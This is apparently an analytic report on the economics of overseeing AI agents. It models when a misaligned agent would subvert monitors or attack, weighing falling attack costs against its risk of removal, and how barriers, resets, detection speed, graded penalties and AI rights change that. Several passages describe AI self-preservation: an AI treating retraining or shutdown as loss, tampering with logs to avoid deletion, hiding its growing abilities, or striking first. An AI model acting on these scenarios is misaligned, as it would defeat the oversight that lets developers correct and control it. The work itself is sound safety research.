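If the cost of subverting a barrier falls 13-fold a year, the barrier must start at 3.6 times the critical cost to last until a replacement that takes six months is ready, 13 times for one that takes a year, and 169 times for one that takes two. Cutting the replacement time from two years to six months therefore helps the developer as much as making the barrier 47 times as strong. Faster replacement also helps after a sudden drop in that cost, whereas the extra strength might not.

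### Adjustable costs and scheduled key lengths

Some defenders plan for a barrier to lose its value when they design it. In 1999 Niels Provos and David Mazières published bcrypt, a deliberately slow way of scrambling passwords for storage. An intruder who steals the scrambled passwords has to guess each one and run bcrypt on every guess. The administrator sets a number that controls how much work each guess takes, and adding one to it doubles the work. When computers become twice as fast, the administrator adds one, and each guess takes as long as before.

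Suppose bcrypt takes a tenth of a second per guess. One computer then needs about 13 hours to try all 456,976 four-letter passwords. Adding three to the cost number raises that to just over four days, but each login also takes 0.8 seconds instead of 0.1, and the company needs eight times as much computing power to check logins. Bcrypt works well because an honest user makes one guess where an intruder makes thousands, and because the defender's hardware improves along with the attacker's. If computation gets 1.5 times cheaper each year, adding one to the cost number every 20 months or so is enough. Keeping up with a 13-fold yearly fall in cost would take almost four such increases a year, and logins would soon become too slow unless the defender's own costs fell as fast.

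The system doesn't store the passwords themselves, so the administrator can't update an old record until its owner next logs in. Unused accounts keep the old protection, so the easiest account to break into may have protection that is years out of date.

Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul instead published a timetable for cryptographic keys, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001). They assumed that a 56-bit key gave adequate protection until 1982, that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. For ordinary secret-key ciphers, this gives

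key length in bits = 56 + (2/3 + 1/10) × (year − 1982)

The timetable gives 90 bits for 2026 and adds about 0.77 bits a year, which corresponds to g = 0.53. At that rate, today's usual minimum of 128 bits should last into the 2070s. A 13-fold yearly fall would require adding 3.7 bits a year.

Lenstra and Verheul also allowed for better methods of attack. They assumed that mathematical progress would halve the work of breaking RSA, a widely used public-key system, every 18 months, on top of the gains from hardware. They could estimate this rate from about two decades of progress on factoring. An AI developer has to separate skill from computation in the same way. This approach works for steady progress, but it can't predict the year in which somebody will find a much better method.

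### Resetting faster than the agent can profit

When a defender can't keep an attacker out, regular resets may still make breaking in unprofitable. Marten van Dijk, Ari Juels, Alina Oprea and Ronald Rivest studied this in *FlipIt* (2013), a game in which two players compete for control of a resource such as a password or a server. Either player can seize control at any moment, at a fixed cost, but neither can see who is in control without moving. Each player's score is their share of time in control minus the cost of their moves.

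Suppose the defender resets the system α times a year at even intervals, and the attacker doesn't know when the resets fall. A break-in happens on average halfway between two of them, so the attacker keeps control for 1/(2α) years. If control is worth 1 a year and a break-in costs k, attacking pays only if

1/(2α) > k, that is, α < 1/(2k)

Moving faster than the defender doesn't help the attacker, because it already has control when it makes most of the extra moves. So if the defender resets more than 1/(2k) times a year, the attacker's best option is to give up.

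The 1/(2k) threshold holds only if the attacker doesn't know when resets happen. An attacker who can see the resets will strike just after each one and keep control until the next, so the defender has to reset more than 1/k times a year, twice as often. An AI agent working inside a system can probably see when its access expires, so a developer should plan for the higher rate.

Even the easier threshold becomes hard to meet as the cost of a break-in, k, falls. Suppose k equals the value of three and a half days of control, so that resetting slightly more than once a week is enough. If k falls 13-fold in a year, the defender has to reset about every 13 hours. If it falls 13-fold again the next year, the defender has to reset about every hour.

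Whether the defender can afford that depends on the cost of each reset. If a reset costs as much as one hour of control is worth, weekly resets use up 0.6% of the value of the system. If resets must become 13 times as frequent each year, they use up 8% after one year and all of it after two. If the developer automates the resets and their cost also falls 13-fold a year, the share stays at 0.6%. Resets are therefore a good defence when a program can do them, as with temporary passwords and access tokens, but not when each takes an hour of somebody's attention.

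The game also assumes that a reset takes away everything the attacker gained. A new password ends an agent's access to a server but doesn't retrieve files the agent has already copied elsewhere.

### Barriers that cost the defender in proportion

The best barriers take much less effort to strengthen than to defeat. Moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key in AES, the standard secret-key cipher, takes about 40% more computation and multiplies the work of guessing the key by 2^128. Even if the cost of that work fell 13-fold every year, the longer key would add almost 35 years of protection.

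Few ways of overseeing an AI let a developer make subversion much harder with little extra effort. If reviewers read ten times as many of an agent's actions, the developer pays for ten times as many hours, but the effort the agent needs to get past them may rise less than tenfold. A monitor that thinks for ten times as long uses ten times the computation. Long keys can protect stored files and approval signatures with very little extra computation, but an agent that tricks a reviewer into signing never has to guess the key. The long keys then protect routes the agent wasn't going to use, and the overall increase in difficulty depends on measures that take more resources to strengthen, such as review.

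Eric Budish described the extreme case in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (2018). Bitcoin keeps its record of payments honest by having many participants, called miners, do computation all the time. Someone who can do more computation than all the others combined can rewrite recent payments. If the miners spend c dollars an hour, an attack that lasts for H hours costs roughly H·c. To deter it when the prize is V,

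H·c > V, that is, c > V/H

The attacker pays only for the H hours of the attack, but the miners pay for every hour of the year, and their users ultimately fund this. If an attack takes 10 hours and would gain $1 million, honest miners must spend over $100,000 an hour to make it unprofitable, or about $876 million a year. If the prize grows tenfold to $10 million, the miners' spending must also grow tenfold. Cheaper computation doesn't help, because both sides buy it at the same price.

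An AI monitor has the same problem if it can catch an agent only by using more computation than the agent does. The monitor has to maintain that level of computation all the time, while the agent needs to exceed it only during an attempt at subversion. The cost of this oversight grows in proportion to the value of the work that companies entrust to agents.

Budish's analysis also shows that deterrence costs less if an attacker needs specialised mining machines that would become worthless once the attack destroyed confidence in Bitcoin. In the example above, honest spending of little more than $10,000 an hour, a tenth of the original figure, would deter an attacker who was certain to lose $900,000 of equipment. Similarly, a developer can deter an AI agent with a much cheaper monitor if the agent would lose a valuable position by attacking and knows it.

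## Working out whether the agent will wait

A developer can use the rate at which an attack gets easier to estimate when it will become worthwhile for the agent. The agent can attack then or wait. It may gain more by waiting if the attack is still getting easier, but its developer may catch, retrain or replace it in the meantime.

### A simple timing model

Economists ask a similar question about a firm that can build a factory now or wait until construction gets cheaper. Their calculation can be adapted to an agent considering subversion, but only as an illustration, since nobody has shown that an AI agent decides this way.

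As before, V is the prize, C₀ is what an attack costs today, and g is the yearly rate at which that cost falls. The agent discounts later gains at a yearly rate r. It also faces a loss hazard λ, the yearly rate at which a waiting agent loses its chance through detection, retraining or replacement. With λ = 1, an agent keeps its chance for a year on average, and with λ = 0.1, for ten years. An attack planned for t years from now is worth

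e^(−(r+λ)t)·(V − C₀·e^(−gt))

and the agent picks the t that makes this as large as possible. If the cost has fallen to C, waiting a little longer saves the agent money at the rate g·C, but discounting and the risk of removal lose it value at the rate (r + λ)·(V − C). At first the saving is larger. The agent attacks when the two are equal, which happens when

C = V·(r + λ)/(r + λ + g)

So the agent attacks once the cost has fallen to the fraction (r + λ)/(r + λ + g) of the prize. That fraction is less than one, so the agent waits beyond the day when it would first break even. The date of the attack is

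t = ln(C₀·(r + λ + g)/(V·(r + λ)))/g

A barrier that multiplies C₀ by M adds the same ln(M)/g to this date as to the break-even date, however patient the agent is. The chance that the agent still has its opportunity by then is e^(−λt), so the barrier multiplies the chance of an attack ever happening by

e^(−λ·ln(M)/g) = M^(−λ/g)

Suppose the prize is worth 1,000 and an attack costs 10,000 today. Let the cost fall 13-fold a year, as Roodman's benchmark prices did, so that g = 2.565, and let r be 0.05. The agent would break even after 0.90 years. The table shows when the agent would attack if it still could, and how likely it is to still be able to attack by then.

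| Loss hazard (λ) | Cost when it attacks | Date, in years | Chance of attack | Date with tenfold barrier | Chance with tenfold barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 2.44 | 100% | 3.34 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 55 | 2.03 | 82% | 2.92 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 177 | 1.57 | 46% | 2.47 | 29% |
| 1 | 290 | 1.38 | 25% | 2.28 | 10% |
| 3 | 543 | 1.14 | 3% | 2.03 | 0.2% |

The tenfold barrier delays any attack by 0.9 years in every row. When λ is 1, the developer will probably remove the agent during that extra time, and the chance of an attack falls from 25% to 10%. When λ is 0.1, removal in that time is unlikely, and the chance falls only from 82% to 75%. If nothing ever removes the agent, the barrier delays the attack without making it less likely.

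Raising the hazard λ helps much more than strengthening the barrier in this example. Increasing λ from 0.1 to 1 cuts the chance of an attack from 82% to 25%. With λ still at 0.1, a barrier would have to make the attack about 13 trillion times as difficult to achieve the same reduction. But a higher λ also means that any attack comes earlier, because the agent has less to gain by waiting. A developer who starts checking agents more often should expect fewer attacks but prepare for them sooner.

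The formula for M works only if the agent was already waiting. Suppose an attack costs 100 today and λ is 1. The agent attacks immediately at any cost below 290, so doubling the cost to 200 changes nothing. A barrier that raises the cost tenfold makes the agent wait about six months, which cuts the chance of an attack from 100% to 62%. If the agent had already been waiting, the same barrier would have multiplied the chance by 0.41.

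If the cost doesn't fall at all (g = 0), the agent gains nothing by waiting, so the cost deters it for good if it is above the prize and not at all if it is below. If the developer strengthens the barrier even slightly more slowly than the agent's capability grows, an agent that keeps its chance to attack for long enough will take it.

### Where the model can mislead

The model simplifies a great deal, and some of its assumptions matter more than others.

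| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The cost falls smoothly | A sudden discovery can make the attack worthwhile at once, even behind a strong barrier |
| The prize stays the same | An agent that expects a larger prize later waits longer. If the prize grows faster than r + λ, waiting always pays |
| An attack always succeeds | An agent whose chance of success is rising has another reason to wait |
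| The agent gets one attempt | An agent that loses little by failing may start trying much earlier |
| The agent has no rivals | A rival that might take the prize first adds to λ |
| The agent knows g and λ | An agent that overestimates λ, or underestimates g, attacks too early |
| The loss hazard is constant | An agent that knows when its developer will retire it has a deadline |
| Complying is worth nothing | A well-treated agent gives something up by attacking |

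A known retirement date can deter the agent completely if it is early enough. If the developer is certain to retire the agent in nine months, an attack will cost about 1,460 on its last day, which is more than the prize, so the agent never attacks. If the developer instead replaces agents at random, after nine months on average, the chance of an attack is 18%, because some agents last long enough for the cost to fall. If the fixed date were a year away, an attack would cost only 769 by then, and the agent would do best to attack just before it was retired.

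The value of complying matters most in the long run. If an agent expects B from complying and would lose it by attacking, the prize in the formulas becomes V − B. With λ at 0.1, B = 400 delays the attack by only about two and a half months. But if B is at least as large as V, the agent never attacks, even when its attack cost is zero. As an agent grows more capable, its attack cost and its risk of failing and being penalized both approach zero. The value of complying can remain despite both changes, unless the developer raises λ by removing well-behaved agents too.

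An agent's impatience helps the developer only slightly, and can hurt. If the prize stays at 1,000, an agent with λ = 0.1 and a discount rate of 1 attacks after 1.37 years instead of 2.03. It is also more likely to attack (87% instead of 82%), because the developer has less time to remove it first. But an impatient agent usually values a lasting prize less, which is why patient agents accepted higher attack costs in the one-shot model. An income of 50 a year is worth 1,000 at a discount rate of 0.05 but only 50 at a rate of 1. With that prize, the impatient agent attacks after 2.53 years and has a 78% chance of getting that far. The added delay is short because attack costs fall 13-fold a year, so even a prize worth a twentieth as much soon becomes worth taking.

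### How patient would an AI be?

An AI that wants to preserve its goals has reasons to hurry. Further training might change those goals, either by accident or because the developer is trying to correct them. The developer might also replace the AI with a better model. People might not care whether a model with one strange goal replaces a model with another, but for the first model this could be as bad as being destroyed. It would have to weigh how fast its goals were likely to change against how fast its chances of success were improving. If it decided to act early, it would attack while still fairly weak, and its developer might learn from the attempt.

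Governments face a similar choice about when to use secret ways into a rival's computers. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models a government that can use such an exploit now or save it for a more important occasion. The stakes vary at random from year to year. Using the exploit may reveal it, but the rival may also fix the flaw while the exploit sits unused. Axelrod and Iliev define persistence as the chance that an unused exploit still works a year later, which corresponds to e^(−λ) in the timing model.

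In their main example, using the exploit halves its chance of surviving the year. If persistence is only 10%, the government should use the exploit immediately, however low the stakes. At 90% it should wait for a roll of at least 3, and at 100% for at least 4. The government is waiting for a larger prize and the agent for a lower cost, but both act sooner when they expect to lose their chance. The government should also be more patient when using the exploit is likely to reveal it, or when a few rare occasions matter far more than the rest.

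Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to Stuxnet, the program that disabled about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. It relied on four unknown flaws, any of which somebody might have fixed, so its makers had good reason to use it quickly. They had also hidden it well enough to avoid detection for 17 months. The model fits the case, but Axelrod and Iliev chose the case knowing how it had turned out.

They also cite a finding that researchers independently rediscovered only 3% to 5% of flaws in two web browsers within three years, a hazard of 0.01 to 0.02 a year. AI models that search for flaws have probably raised this rate since 2014. But if a blind spot in a monitor lasts nearly as long, most of λ must come from what the developer does to the agent rather than from the blind spot disappearing. Part of λ also comes from catching agents that misbehave. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor,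 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, which would lower λ.

An AI might wait a long time before acting because it doesn't age. Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that a hostile AI could spend decades gathering resources and winning trust while people came to depend on it for power, finance and healthcare. By the time it acted, they would hardly be able to resist.

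An AI that doesn't age may still have reason not to wait, because its developer can switch it off. To have an even chance of lasting thirty years, it must face a risk of removal of no more than about 2.3% a year, and developers now replace models far more often than that. The timing model also suggests that an AI would rarely need to wait decades. If the cost of subversion falls 13-fold a year, even an agent with no risk of removal attacks after about two and a half years. If the cost fell by only about 10% a year, the agent would wait 34 years. Yampolskiy describes a different case, in which an AI's prize and chance of success keep growing because people increasingly rely on it. That could justify a very long wait, but only for an AI that is already too useful to replace.

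An agent can find waiting worthwhile even if it doesn't care about the distant future. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith points out that if AI progress is very fast while a model is in training, the model may not have to wait long. But fast progress also means that models are replaced more often, which gives the agent a reason to hurry.

The agent also has options besides attacking and waiting. An agent with unusual aims and moderate abilities might do better by openly persuading people, or by earning money and spending it on those aims. Developers could see this behaviour and train against it, but that might leave them mainly with agents that don't pursue their aims openly.

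*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) discusses why alien civilisations might lie dormant for a very long time. It argues that discounting the future is rational in a dangerous environment, but that impatient civilisations may never finish the longest projects, so only patient ones would act on the largest scales. Similarly, impatient AI agents are more likely to attempt subversion early and get caught, so developers who judge the patience of all agents from the ones they have caught will probably underestimate it.

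### Waiting on a successor's behalf

An agent that expects its developer to replace it may still wait if it thinks its replacement will want the same things. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Sceptics find it implausible that a model would care about little except an eventual takeover and also identify with models that don't exist yet. They expect the tendency to pursue hidden goals to change gradually between generations, so developers would notice clumsy attempts long before a model could succeed.

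The opposing view is that models trained in similar ways may have similar aims. A model could then not care whether it succeeds itself or a stronger successor does. Developers might not see the warning signs, because the only schemers they could study would be those too weak to hide. *Scheming AIs* describes a model at a second-tier company that expects a general AI uprising within a few years and behaves well in training so that it can take part. Such a model would have less to gain, because it would also have to consider how much influence its own values would have afterwards.

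The timing model can represent this disagreement with one more number. Let k be the chance that a replacement shares the agent's aims completely. If replacement is the only hazard, the opportunity disappears at a yearly rate of only

λ·(1 − k)

Suppose the developer replaces the model once a year on average (λ = 1). If replacements never share its aims, the chance of an attack is 25%, as before. If replacements share its aims 90% of the time, the effective hazard is 0.1 and the chance that some model in the series attacks is 82%. If they always do, an attack is certain. Retiring an agent therefore protects the developer very little if its successor has the same aims, and the same is true of setting a fixed retirement date.

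The incidents of 2026 don't settle the dispute. The models involved seem to have been pursuing their immediate tasks, not waiting for a successor, though a model that was skilled at waiting would leave little evidence of it. A developer who wants to count routine replacement as protection should therefore look for evidence that the successor's aims differ from those of the model it replaces. Training the successor on the same data with the same methods gives little reason to expect different aims.

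### When the other side can see the agent growing stronger

Like the developer, the agent can have a reason to act early or late. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon modeled why states fight when both would do better to make a deal. In his model, two sides want shares of the same resources, and war destroys some of them. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resources, each expects to get 40% of the original total by fighting. Both sides would therefore do better with any split that gives each more than 40%. Fearon and, later, Robert Powell studied what goes wrong when neither side can trust the other to keep such a deal. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies their work to AI.

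Problems arise when one side is growing stronger. Suppose humans and an AI divide one unit of resources this year and another next year. Humans would have a 90% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 20% chance next year. A war destroys 20% of the resources, and whoever wins this year keeps what is left of both years' units. If humans fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 units.

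If humans keep the peace, they can take at most the whole unit this year. Next year the AI could expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 by fighting, so it won't accept less, and humans get at most 0.36. Peace is therefore worth no more than 1.36 to humans, and they do better to fight now. Both sides would have preferred a deal that gave humans 1.6 units over the two years and the AI 0.4. But the AI can't credibly promise to accept 0.4 next year, when it could get 0.64 by force.

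The size of the shift matters a lot. If humans' chance of winning fell only to 70%, they could expect at least 0.56 next year without a deal, and peace would be worth at least 1.56. According to Goldstein, Fearon argued that states can often bargain their way through gradual shifts, so sudden ones are the most dangerous. A fast shift also leaves the weakening side less time to find allies or strengthen itself. Goldstein expects AI to produce large, sudden shifts because developers keep adding computing power and data, new abilities sometimes appear abruptly, and AI systems may improve other AI systems.

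Humans could therefore have a motive to strike first, and an AI that foresees this could strike before they do. In the timing model, the threat of a human first strike is part of λ, so it makes the agent attack earlier. The threat also gives the agent a reason to hide its growing abilities.

Some bargains would change the balance of power between humans and AI. In Goldstein's example, an AI that agrees to have an off-switch becomes weaker, and so less able to insist on whatever it received in return. Humans have the same problem with letting an AI improve itself, since even a limited concession makes it stronger in the next negotiation.

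Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. The timing model supports this, because a slower fall in attack costs gives the developer more time to remove the agent. With λ at 1, halving g cuts the chance of an attack from 25% to 9%, a slightly larger reduction than a tenfold barrier gives. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that humans and AIs could build up a long series of small, profitable trades. This would raise the value of complying, but each side would still have to believe that the other would keep trading after the balance of power changed.

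The bargaining model applies only to AIs that are roughly as powerful as humans. Goldstein notes that a vastly stronger AI would have no need to bargain, just as people don't bargain with the ants whose hills they step on. Much weaker AIs pose little danger, and an agent that a company can switch off at any moment is one of them. The company can shut it down without a war and lose little besides the agent's work, so being ready to act early raises λ without much sacrifice. That changes if the agent could resist, or if a hospital or power grid depended on it so heavily that shutting it down would do serious damage.

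### When delay becomes prevention

A barrier that only delays an attack can still prevent it if the defender responds in time. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, measured defences this way. A barrier is strong enough if

P > D + R

where P is how long the barrier holds, D is how long the defender takes to detect the attack, and R is how long it takes to respond. In an article for Cyber Defense Magazine, Schwartau gives the example of a jewellery shop whose window offers no protection. If the alarm goes off after one second and the police arrive two minutes later, robbers have 121 seconds to work in. A window that held for three minutes would defeat them, even though they could eventually break it.

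The US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* has a similar rule for buildings. The time an intruder needs to get through the barriers and cross the space between them should match the time the guards need to respond. The intruder's time counts only from the moment someone or something first detects them. A thick outer wall adds nothing to P if a burglar can get through it unnoticed, so sensors are usually more useful on the outside of a building than deep inside.

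Suppose an agent needs 10,000 actions to subvert some oversight. At three actions a minute, about the pace of the agents at Hugging Face, it would need 56 hours. If people review the logs once a day and need two hours to cut off the agent's access, they will stop it within 26 hours. But 100 copies of the agent dividing the work evenly would finish in 33 minutes. The developer would then need an automatic monitor, which might detect and stop an attack in ten minutes.

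This margin shrinks as capability grows. If the time an attack takes fell 13-fold a year, as the cost does in the timing model, the daily review would be too slow for even a single agent after about three and a half months. The ten-minute monitor would remain fast enough for about 27 months. Speeding up detection and response gives the defender more time, as strengthening the barrier does, and may be much cheaper. Neither helps if the agent can finish without anyone noticing, since D is then unlimited.

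Over longer periods, the developer can use a delay to build a better barrier. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, studies a related problem, in which a company gives a powerful AI model to selected defenders before releasing it to everyone. The head start is useful only if the defenders put their protection in place before adversaries obtain a similar model elsewhere and before the public release. If defenders finish at a yearly rate μ, adversaries succeed at a yearly rate a, and the release comes after τ years, the chance that the defenders are first is

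μ/(μ + a) × (1 − e^(−(μ+a)τ))

With μ = 0.5 and a = 4, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time. Extending it indefinitely would hardly help, because the defenders finish before the adversaries only one time in nine. Commey concludes that the length of a head start is a poor guide to its value unless the defenders' speed is also known.

The same formula can describe, by analogy, an agent under oversight. Let μ be the rate at which the developer finishes a better barrier, a the rate at which a sudden discovery defeats the old one, and τ the time at which the agent would otherwise attack. Suppose the new barrier takes two years on average (μ = 0.5) and a is 0.2. If the agent would attack after 1.38 years, the developer has a 44% chance of finishing in time. A tenfold barrier delays the attack to 2.28 years and raises that chance to 57%. Doubling the speed of the work instead raises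 the chance from 44% to 67%.

The analogy is loose in two ways. The formula assumes that the two rates are independent, but better AI could speed up both the developer's work and the discovery. It also assumes that the developer could finish at any moment, even on the first day. If the new barrier takes at least 18 months of work, the developer cannot finish within 1.38 years and needs the extra time from the tenfold barrier.

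## Setting penalties and rewards so that small offences do not lead to large ones

A barrier gives the developer time, but a patient agent may attack once the barrier becomes easy to cross. Penalties and rewards deter the agent through what it stands to lose, which need not shrink as it grows more capable. But they can backfire, because an agent that expects the same penalty for every offence has no reason to choose a small one over a large one.

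### Why the largest penalty isn't always the best

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated a criminal as someone who compares the gain from an offence with the likelihood and size of the punishment. A 10% chance of a $1,000 fine and a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine both cost an offender $100 on average. Catching offenders is expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing, so Becker's reasoning seems to favour very large fines that few offenders pay.

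George Stigler argued in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) that punishing every offence severely can encourage larger ones, because a thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000. He used the term "marginal deterrence" for setting penalties so that an offender always has a reason to choose the lesser offence.

Suppose a minor offence is worth 10 to an agent and a major one 30, and the developer detects each half the time. If the penalty is 100 for both, the expected penalty is 50 either way, so an agent already committed to the minor offence gains 20 by moving up to the major one. If the penalty is 30 for the minor offence and 100 for the major one, moving up is still worth an extra 20 but adds 35 to the expected penalty, which leaves the agent 15 worse off.

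An agent with no other reason to offend complies under both schedules. The difference matters for an agent that will offend anyway, perhaps because it values the offence more than the developer realises. The table shows what an agent does if it gets some hidden benefit from either offence, on top of the 10 or 30.

| Hidden benefit | Penalty of 100 for both | Penalties of 30 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
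| 0 | Complies | Complies |
| 15 | Complies | Commits the minor offence |
| 30 | Commits the major offence | Commits the minor offence |

With a lighter penalty for the minor offence, agents with a hidden benefit between 5 and 20 therefore commit a minor offence that the flat penalty would have prevented. Economists, including Steven Shavell in a 1992 note on marginal deterrence, have studied this trade-off between preventing offences altogether and keeping them small. If the minor offence is reading a file without permission and the major one is disabling a monitor, a developer should probably accept some extra unauthorised reading to protect the monitor.

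The developer can also keep the penalty fixed and make detection more likely for worse offences. With a penalty of 100 for both offences, catching the minor one 15% of the time and the major one 50% of the time gives the same expected penalties of 15 and 50. But a monitor that reads everything an agent does may detect large and small offences equally often. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png studied this case in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (1994), assuming that offenders choose how much harm to do. They found that for less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm, and that the law should allow some very minor acts.

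### What happened under three-strikes laws

Under California's 1994 three-strikes law, anyone with two serious or violent felonies on record faced 25 years to life for a further felony of any kind. Gary Ewing received that sentence for stealing three golf clubs, and the US Supreme Court upheld it in 2003. Because the law made the penalties for minor and serious felonies more alike, an offender in his position had much less reason than before to prefer theft to armed robbery.

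In *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb* (2008), Radha Iyengar used criminal records to estimate that the law reduced offending by about 20% among people with one strike and 28% among people with two. But among people with two strikes, the probability of committing a violent crime rose by 9 percentage points. Some offenders also moved to neighbouring states with milder laws, much as thieves switched to cars without immobilisers.

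Part of the rise in violence could come from a change in who offends. Suppose people with two strikes would have committed 100 crimes, 20 of them violent, and the law prevents 28 of the non-violent ones. The violent share rises from 20% to 28% even though nobody has switched to a more serious crime. A researcher has to rule this out to show that the penalties pushed offenders towards more serious crimes.

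Researchers also disagree about how much the law deterred anyone. Franklin Zimring and colleagues found little sign of deterrence among the people it targeted, but Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok estimated that it cut arrests among people with two strikes by 17% to 20%. Thomas Marvell and Carlisle Moody compared states and found that homicides rose by 10% to 12% soon after three-strikes laws came in, possibly because offenders killed witnesses to avoid a life sentence. But most of those states hardly used their laws, so such a large effect is hard to believe. The evidence reasonably supports the idea that flat penalties can make offences worse, but it does not support any particular estimate of how much.

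### When every fault means deletion

A developer may penalise an AI agent equally for every offence without intending to. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI whose goals differ from its owner's already expects the owner to switch it off or reprogram it. No fine or criminal penalty can make it worse off than that, so threatening one adds no deterrence. They cite Stigler, who made the same point about capital punishment.

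Suppose an agent has exceeded its permissions by mistake. The chance of discovery is 50%, or 20% if the agent deletes the log. If the developer deletes agents for any fault, and the agent counts deletion as a loss of 100, tampering with the log reduces its expected loss from 50 to 20. If the penalty for the original mistake is only 10, but tampering is still punished by deletion, the agent does better to leave the log alone, because its expected loss is then 5 rather than 20. The developer can improve on this by reducing the penalty to 3 for an agent that reports its own mistake, since that is less than the expected loss of 5 from staying quiet.

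The developer may misjudge which penalties are small. Engineers routinely retrain a model to correct its faults, and consider this a mild response. But a model that wants to keep its goals might regard retraining as no better than deletion. It would then face the maximum penalty for every fault the engineers try to fix.

Developers also have good reasons to remove an agent that has done something dangerous, regardless of how this affects its incentives. They can still grade the penalties by withdrawing access for small faults and taking the agent out of service only for serious ones. They might also store the model instead of deleting it, which leaves deletion as a further penalty. Graded penalties help only if the agent knows what they are and believes developers will apply them.

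When a penalty is light, agents may treat the offence as allowed so long as they accept the penalty, as some models seemed to in the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues. A developer who lowers the penalty for a minor offence should therefore keep stating plainly that the offence is forbidden, and test how agents respond.

### An agent that chooses how much to divert

Some offences are a matter of degree. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an AI agent to which a firm has given an amount A of computing capacity. The agent spends b of it on an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without doing the work that the test was meant to measure, and the rest on useful work. It cares about the firm's profit, Π, as well as its score on the unauthorised task, and chooses b to maximise

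m·Π(A − b) + ψ·log(1 + b/b₀)

The weight ψ is how much the agent cares about the score, and b₀ controls how quickly extra diversion stops adding to it. The factor m is the share of profit that the firm can expect to keep after allowing for the risk of a disaster. If the agent diverts anything, it continues until

m·Π′(A − b) = ψ/(b₀ + b)

The left side is the expected profit lost by diverting one more unit of capacity, and the right side is the gain in score. The model contains no fines or shutdowns, so the agent is restrained by the value of the useful work it gives up.

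Falling wages strengthen this restraint. When agents throughout the economy divert capacity, firms have less useful AI for people to work with, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, so an agent loses more by diverting it. In Pinter's example, the profit from one more useful unit, before accounting for disaster, is about five times as high when agents divert 87% of capacity as when they divert none.

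Diversion weakens this discipline because it raises the risk of a disaster that destroys output but leaves the agents' scores intact. As the risk grows, m falls and useful work becomes less attractive relative to the unauthorised task, so agents divert more. An agent has less reason to behave well if it expects other agents to ruin the firm anyway.

Pinter's example has two stable equilibria. In the better one, agents divert about 3% of capacity and the risk of disaster is about 14%. In the worse one, they divert about 87% and disaster is almost certain. A third equilibrium, at 35%, is unstable because small errors in what agents expect grow until the agents settle at one of the other two. By the model's formulas, people can expect to keep about 86% of the maximum output in the better equilibrium and 1.5% in the worse one.

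Developers may have to make the unauthorised task much less attractive to end heavy diversion that agents have already settled into than to prevent it. The example sets ψ at 0.023. An equilibrium with little or no diversion exists as long as ψ is below about 0.027, but the bad equilibrium, in which diversion is heavy, disappears only when ψ falls below about 0.017.

More checking doesn't always help. If every firm spends more on verifying its agents' work, useful work increases and wages rise, which makes that work less profitable and partly restores the incentive to divert. Pinter finds that firms can do better by moving some spending from AI capacity to verification.

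These results depend on the agent valuing the firm's profit, since an agent that cared only about its score would ignore prices. The feedback also disappears if a disaster harms the score as much as it harms profits. Pinter asked leading language models for realistic parameter values. The models' central values give a single equilibrium with fairly low diversion, though some of their adverse scenarios imply much larger losses. These values are the models' opinions, not measurements, and the two-equilibrium example is best read as a warning about what could happen.

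### Giving an AI something to lose

If an agent expects no reward for complying, the developer has no reward to take away when it misbehaves. Making compliance more rewarding deters the agent directly and also lets the developer grade penalties, by withdrawing part of the reward for a small offence and all of it for a large one.

Salib and Goldstein use a simple game to argue that this requires legal rights. Humans and an AI each decide whether to attack the other or leave it alone. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

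| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of a possible 3,000. Salib and Goldstein first consider giving the AI a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Humans could still make it work for them, but when it obeyed, it would get 1,500 instead of nothing, and humans would get 3,500. The AI would then obey, since attacking would bring it only 1,000.

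This solution is fragile. Suppose a one-sided attack brings 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would have to transfer at least 1,000 to the AI to make obedience worthwhile, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. The right is also a pure transfer, so humans would gain by withdrawing it later, and the AI knows this.

Salib and Goldstein prefer giving AIs contract and property rights, because trade can benefit both sides. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. A court could enforce a bargain of that size. It could not enforce a promise by either side never to destroy the other, because the court might not survive a breach.

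Whether trade outweighs the gain from an attack depends on how long the AI expects trade to last. Suppose trade would bring each side 200 a year. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent stream is worth 4,000, which raises the value of mutual peace to 7,000. Attacking a peaceful partner brings 5,000. But if the AI sees a 10% yearly risk that humans will end trade, the stream is worth only about 1,300. Peace is then worth 4,300, and the AI attacks. Even when peace is worth 7,000, trade makes it possible but doesn't guarantee it, because each side would still attack if it expected the other to.

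### Paying an agent that dislikes risk

A developer could also pay the AI directly. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, argue that this would be affordable only if the AI disliked risk. A risk-neutral AI, which values a gamble at its average payoff, would turn down anything less than half the universe if it had a 50% chance of seizing all of it. Humans couldn't pay that much, and the AI probably wouldn't believe them if they offered.

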